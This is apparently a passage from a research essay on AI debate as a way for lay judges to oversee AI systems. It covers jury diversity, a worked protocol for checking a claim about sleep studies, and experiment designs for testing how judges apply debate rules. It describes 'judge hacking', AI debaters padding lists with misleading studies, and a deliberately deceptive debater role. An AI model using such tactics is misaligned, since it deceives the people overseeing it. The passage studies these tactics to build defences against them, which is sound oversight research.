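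Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as described by Carro and colleagues, call the exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking" and argue that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. A majority vote preserves any bias that most of the jurors share, so the designer needs judges who make different mistakes. The argument is theoretical and leaves open how diverse the jurors should be, whether they should confer, and whether juries should mix people and AI systems.

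In a study by Carro and colleagues, groups of three people voted nearly 20 points more accurately after a debate than before it. But single judges improved too, and voting added only a few points to their final accuracy. The study also included panels of language models prompted to start with true or false beliefs. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent during the discussion. A model that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for models in the majority. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58 to 64 percent when they discussed a debate without having to agree. These judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. Expanding panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve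 accuracy.

A designer should probably collect the judges' votes before any discussion. Five judges cost five times as much as one, and the money is better spent on people with different training and opinions than on more people like the first.

### A debate redesigned for a lay judge

The following example combines several of these changes with rules from existing debate protocols. Nobody has tested the combination. Suppose a health service wants to know whether most of 600 studies find that exercise improves sleep, but has no time to read them.

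The organiser first defines a supporting study as one that compared people who exercised with people who didn't, measured how well they slept, and found that the exercisers slept better. Alice can either list at least 400 supporting studies or say that there is no clear majority. If the claim is false, at most 300 studies support it, so at least a quarter of the studies on any such list don't. The drawback of this margin is that Alice can't honestly establish a majority of, say, 350 studies.

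Software draws 60 studies at random from the 600 on Alice's list, so neither debater can choose which ones are checked. Bob only has to read these 60, and for each he disputes one of the three requirements. Suppose one study found that 80 people slept better after they took up running, but it included nobody who didn't run. Bob disputes the first requirement, and the judge has to answer one question: "Did this study compare people who exercised with people who did not?"

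Under the question, she sees a quotation from each debater and a short explanation of why it matters. She can also open and search the study, whereas Ought's judges had to depend on quotations alone. The instructions tell her that two AI systems want different answers, that either may mislead her, and that she should answer only for this study. They don't ask her who argued better, and they don't mention the 600 studies or the larger question, which should limit the influence of her own opinion about exercise. Before she begins, she answers five practice questions, including one about a study with an impressive result and no comparison group, and learns the right answers.

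The judge answers 20 questions, and the organiser already knows the answers to five of them. Neither she nor the debaters can tell which five. She earns a flat fee plus $3 for each of the five she gets right, and the instructions explain this in one sentence. Suppose careful reading raises her chance of a right answer from 50 to 90 percent and takes effort she values at 20 cents per question. Reading carefully for all 20 questions then raises her expected bonus by $6, from $7.50 to $13.50, for $4 of effort, so it is worthwhile. She also never gains by giving an answer she thinks is wrong.

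Software rejects Alice's list if eight or more studies fail. Suppose judges wrongly fail 5 percent of the studies that belong on the list and wrongly pass 20 percent of those that don't. On average, an honest list then fails about 3 of 60 checks, and a list that supports a false claim fails at least 14. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the rule rejects an honest list about 1 percent of the time and accepts a false claim at most about 1.5 percent of the time.

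How well the rule works depends on those two error rates. If Alice learns to pad her list with studies whose wording misleads people, judges might pass 80 percent of the studies that don't belong, and the rule would then accept a false claim up to 85 percent of the time. Bob can likewise learn which requirements make judges doubt a good study. If judges wrongly fail 15 percent of the good studies, the rule rejects an honest list about 70 percent of the time.

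The organiser therefore has to measure the error rates after the debaters have practised against real judges. She can instruct a copy of Alice to defend false lists, like the sneaky role in Kirchner and colleagues' work, and ask experts to read a sample of the disputed studies in full. She needs about 250 studies that don't belong to measure a 20 percent error rate to within five percentage points, and several hundred that do belong to measure the other rate. She has to repeat the measurement whenever the debaters get more training.

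The experts could have read all 600 studies themselves with the same effort. The design makes sense only if one measurement can be reused for many debates of the same kind, such as a series of medical questions with the same three requirements. The design also doesn't fix a bad definition. If studies that found no benefit were never published, the judges could answer every question correctly and the health service would still be misled.

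### Separating misunderstanding from misjudgment

To find out whether judges misunderstand their task or misjudge the evidence, an experimenter could give all the judges the same finished debates and vary only the question they have to answer.

To test whether judges follow the rule that a debater whose last statement is false loses, a researcher might prepare 40 debates, each ending in a dispute over one statement whose truth experts have established. In half of them, the debater who loses under the rule should have the right overall answer. For example, a debater might correctly say that there are 168 primes up to 1,000, but end by claiming that 777 is prime. Without such debates, a judge who ignored the rule and chose the more plausible overall answer would look just like one who followed it.

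Each participant reads one debate, and the experimenter assigns her at random to one of three groups:

- The first group reads the rule and names the winner.
- The second group does the same after an explanation of why the rule exists and some practice with feedback.
- The third group never sees the rule. These participants say only whether the last statement is true, and software works out the winner.

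After naming a winner, people in the first two groups say whether the last statement is true, and they can't then change their verdict. There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Last statement | Winner | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct play |
| Right | Wrong | She misunderstood or rejected the rule, or made a slip |
| Wrong | Wrong | She misjudged the evidence and followed the rule |
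| Wrong | Right | Two mistakes cancelled out |

Giving half of the participants a confirmation screen would show how many mistakes are slips. Asking judges briefly why they chose the winner would help distinguish those who misunderstood the rule from those who thought it unfair.

Suppose the third group's answers produce the right winner 80 percent of the time, and the first group names the right winner 65 percent. Both groups read the same debates, so they should misjudge the last statement about equally often. If people's mistakes about the rule are unrelated to their mistakes about the evidence, the first group followed the rule 75 percent of the time, because 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65.

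An experiment with about 135 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Detecting a difference between 70 and 80 percent would take about 290 per group. Carro and colleagues had between 80 and 92 people in each of their main comparisons, too few to detect such a difference reliably. The experimenter should also set her hypotheses and analysis in advance, as Recchia and colleagues did.

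If the second group does as well as the third, explanation and practice are enough, and judges can keep their discretion. If only the third group does well, the designer should have software apply the rule. If all three groups do equally badly, the judges understand the task but can't tell whether the last statement is true. The designer then has to give them better evidence, smaller questions or different colleagues, because a new format for the verdict won't help.
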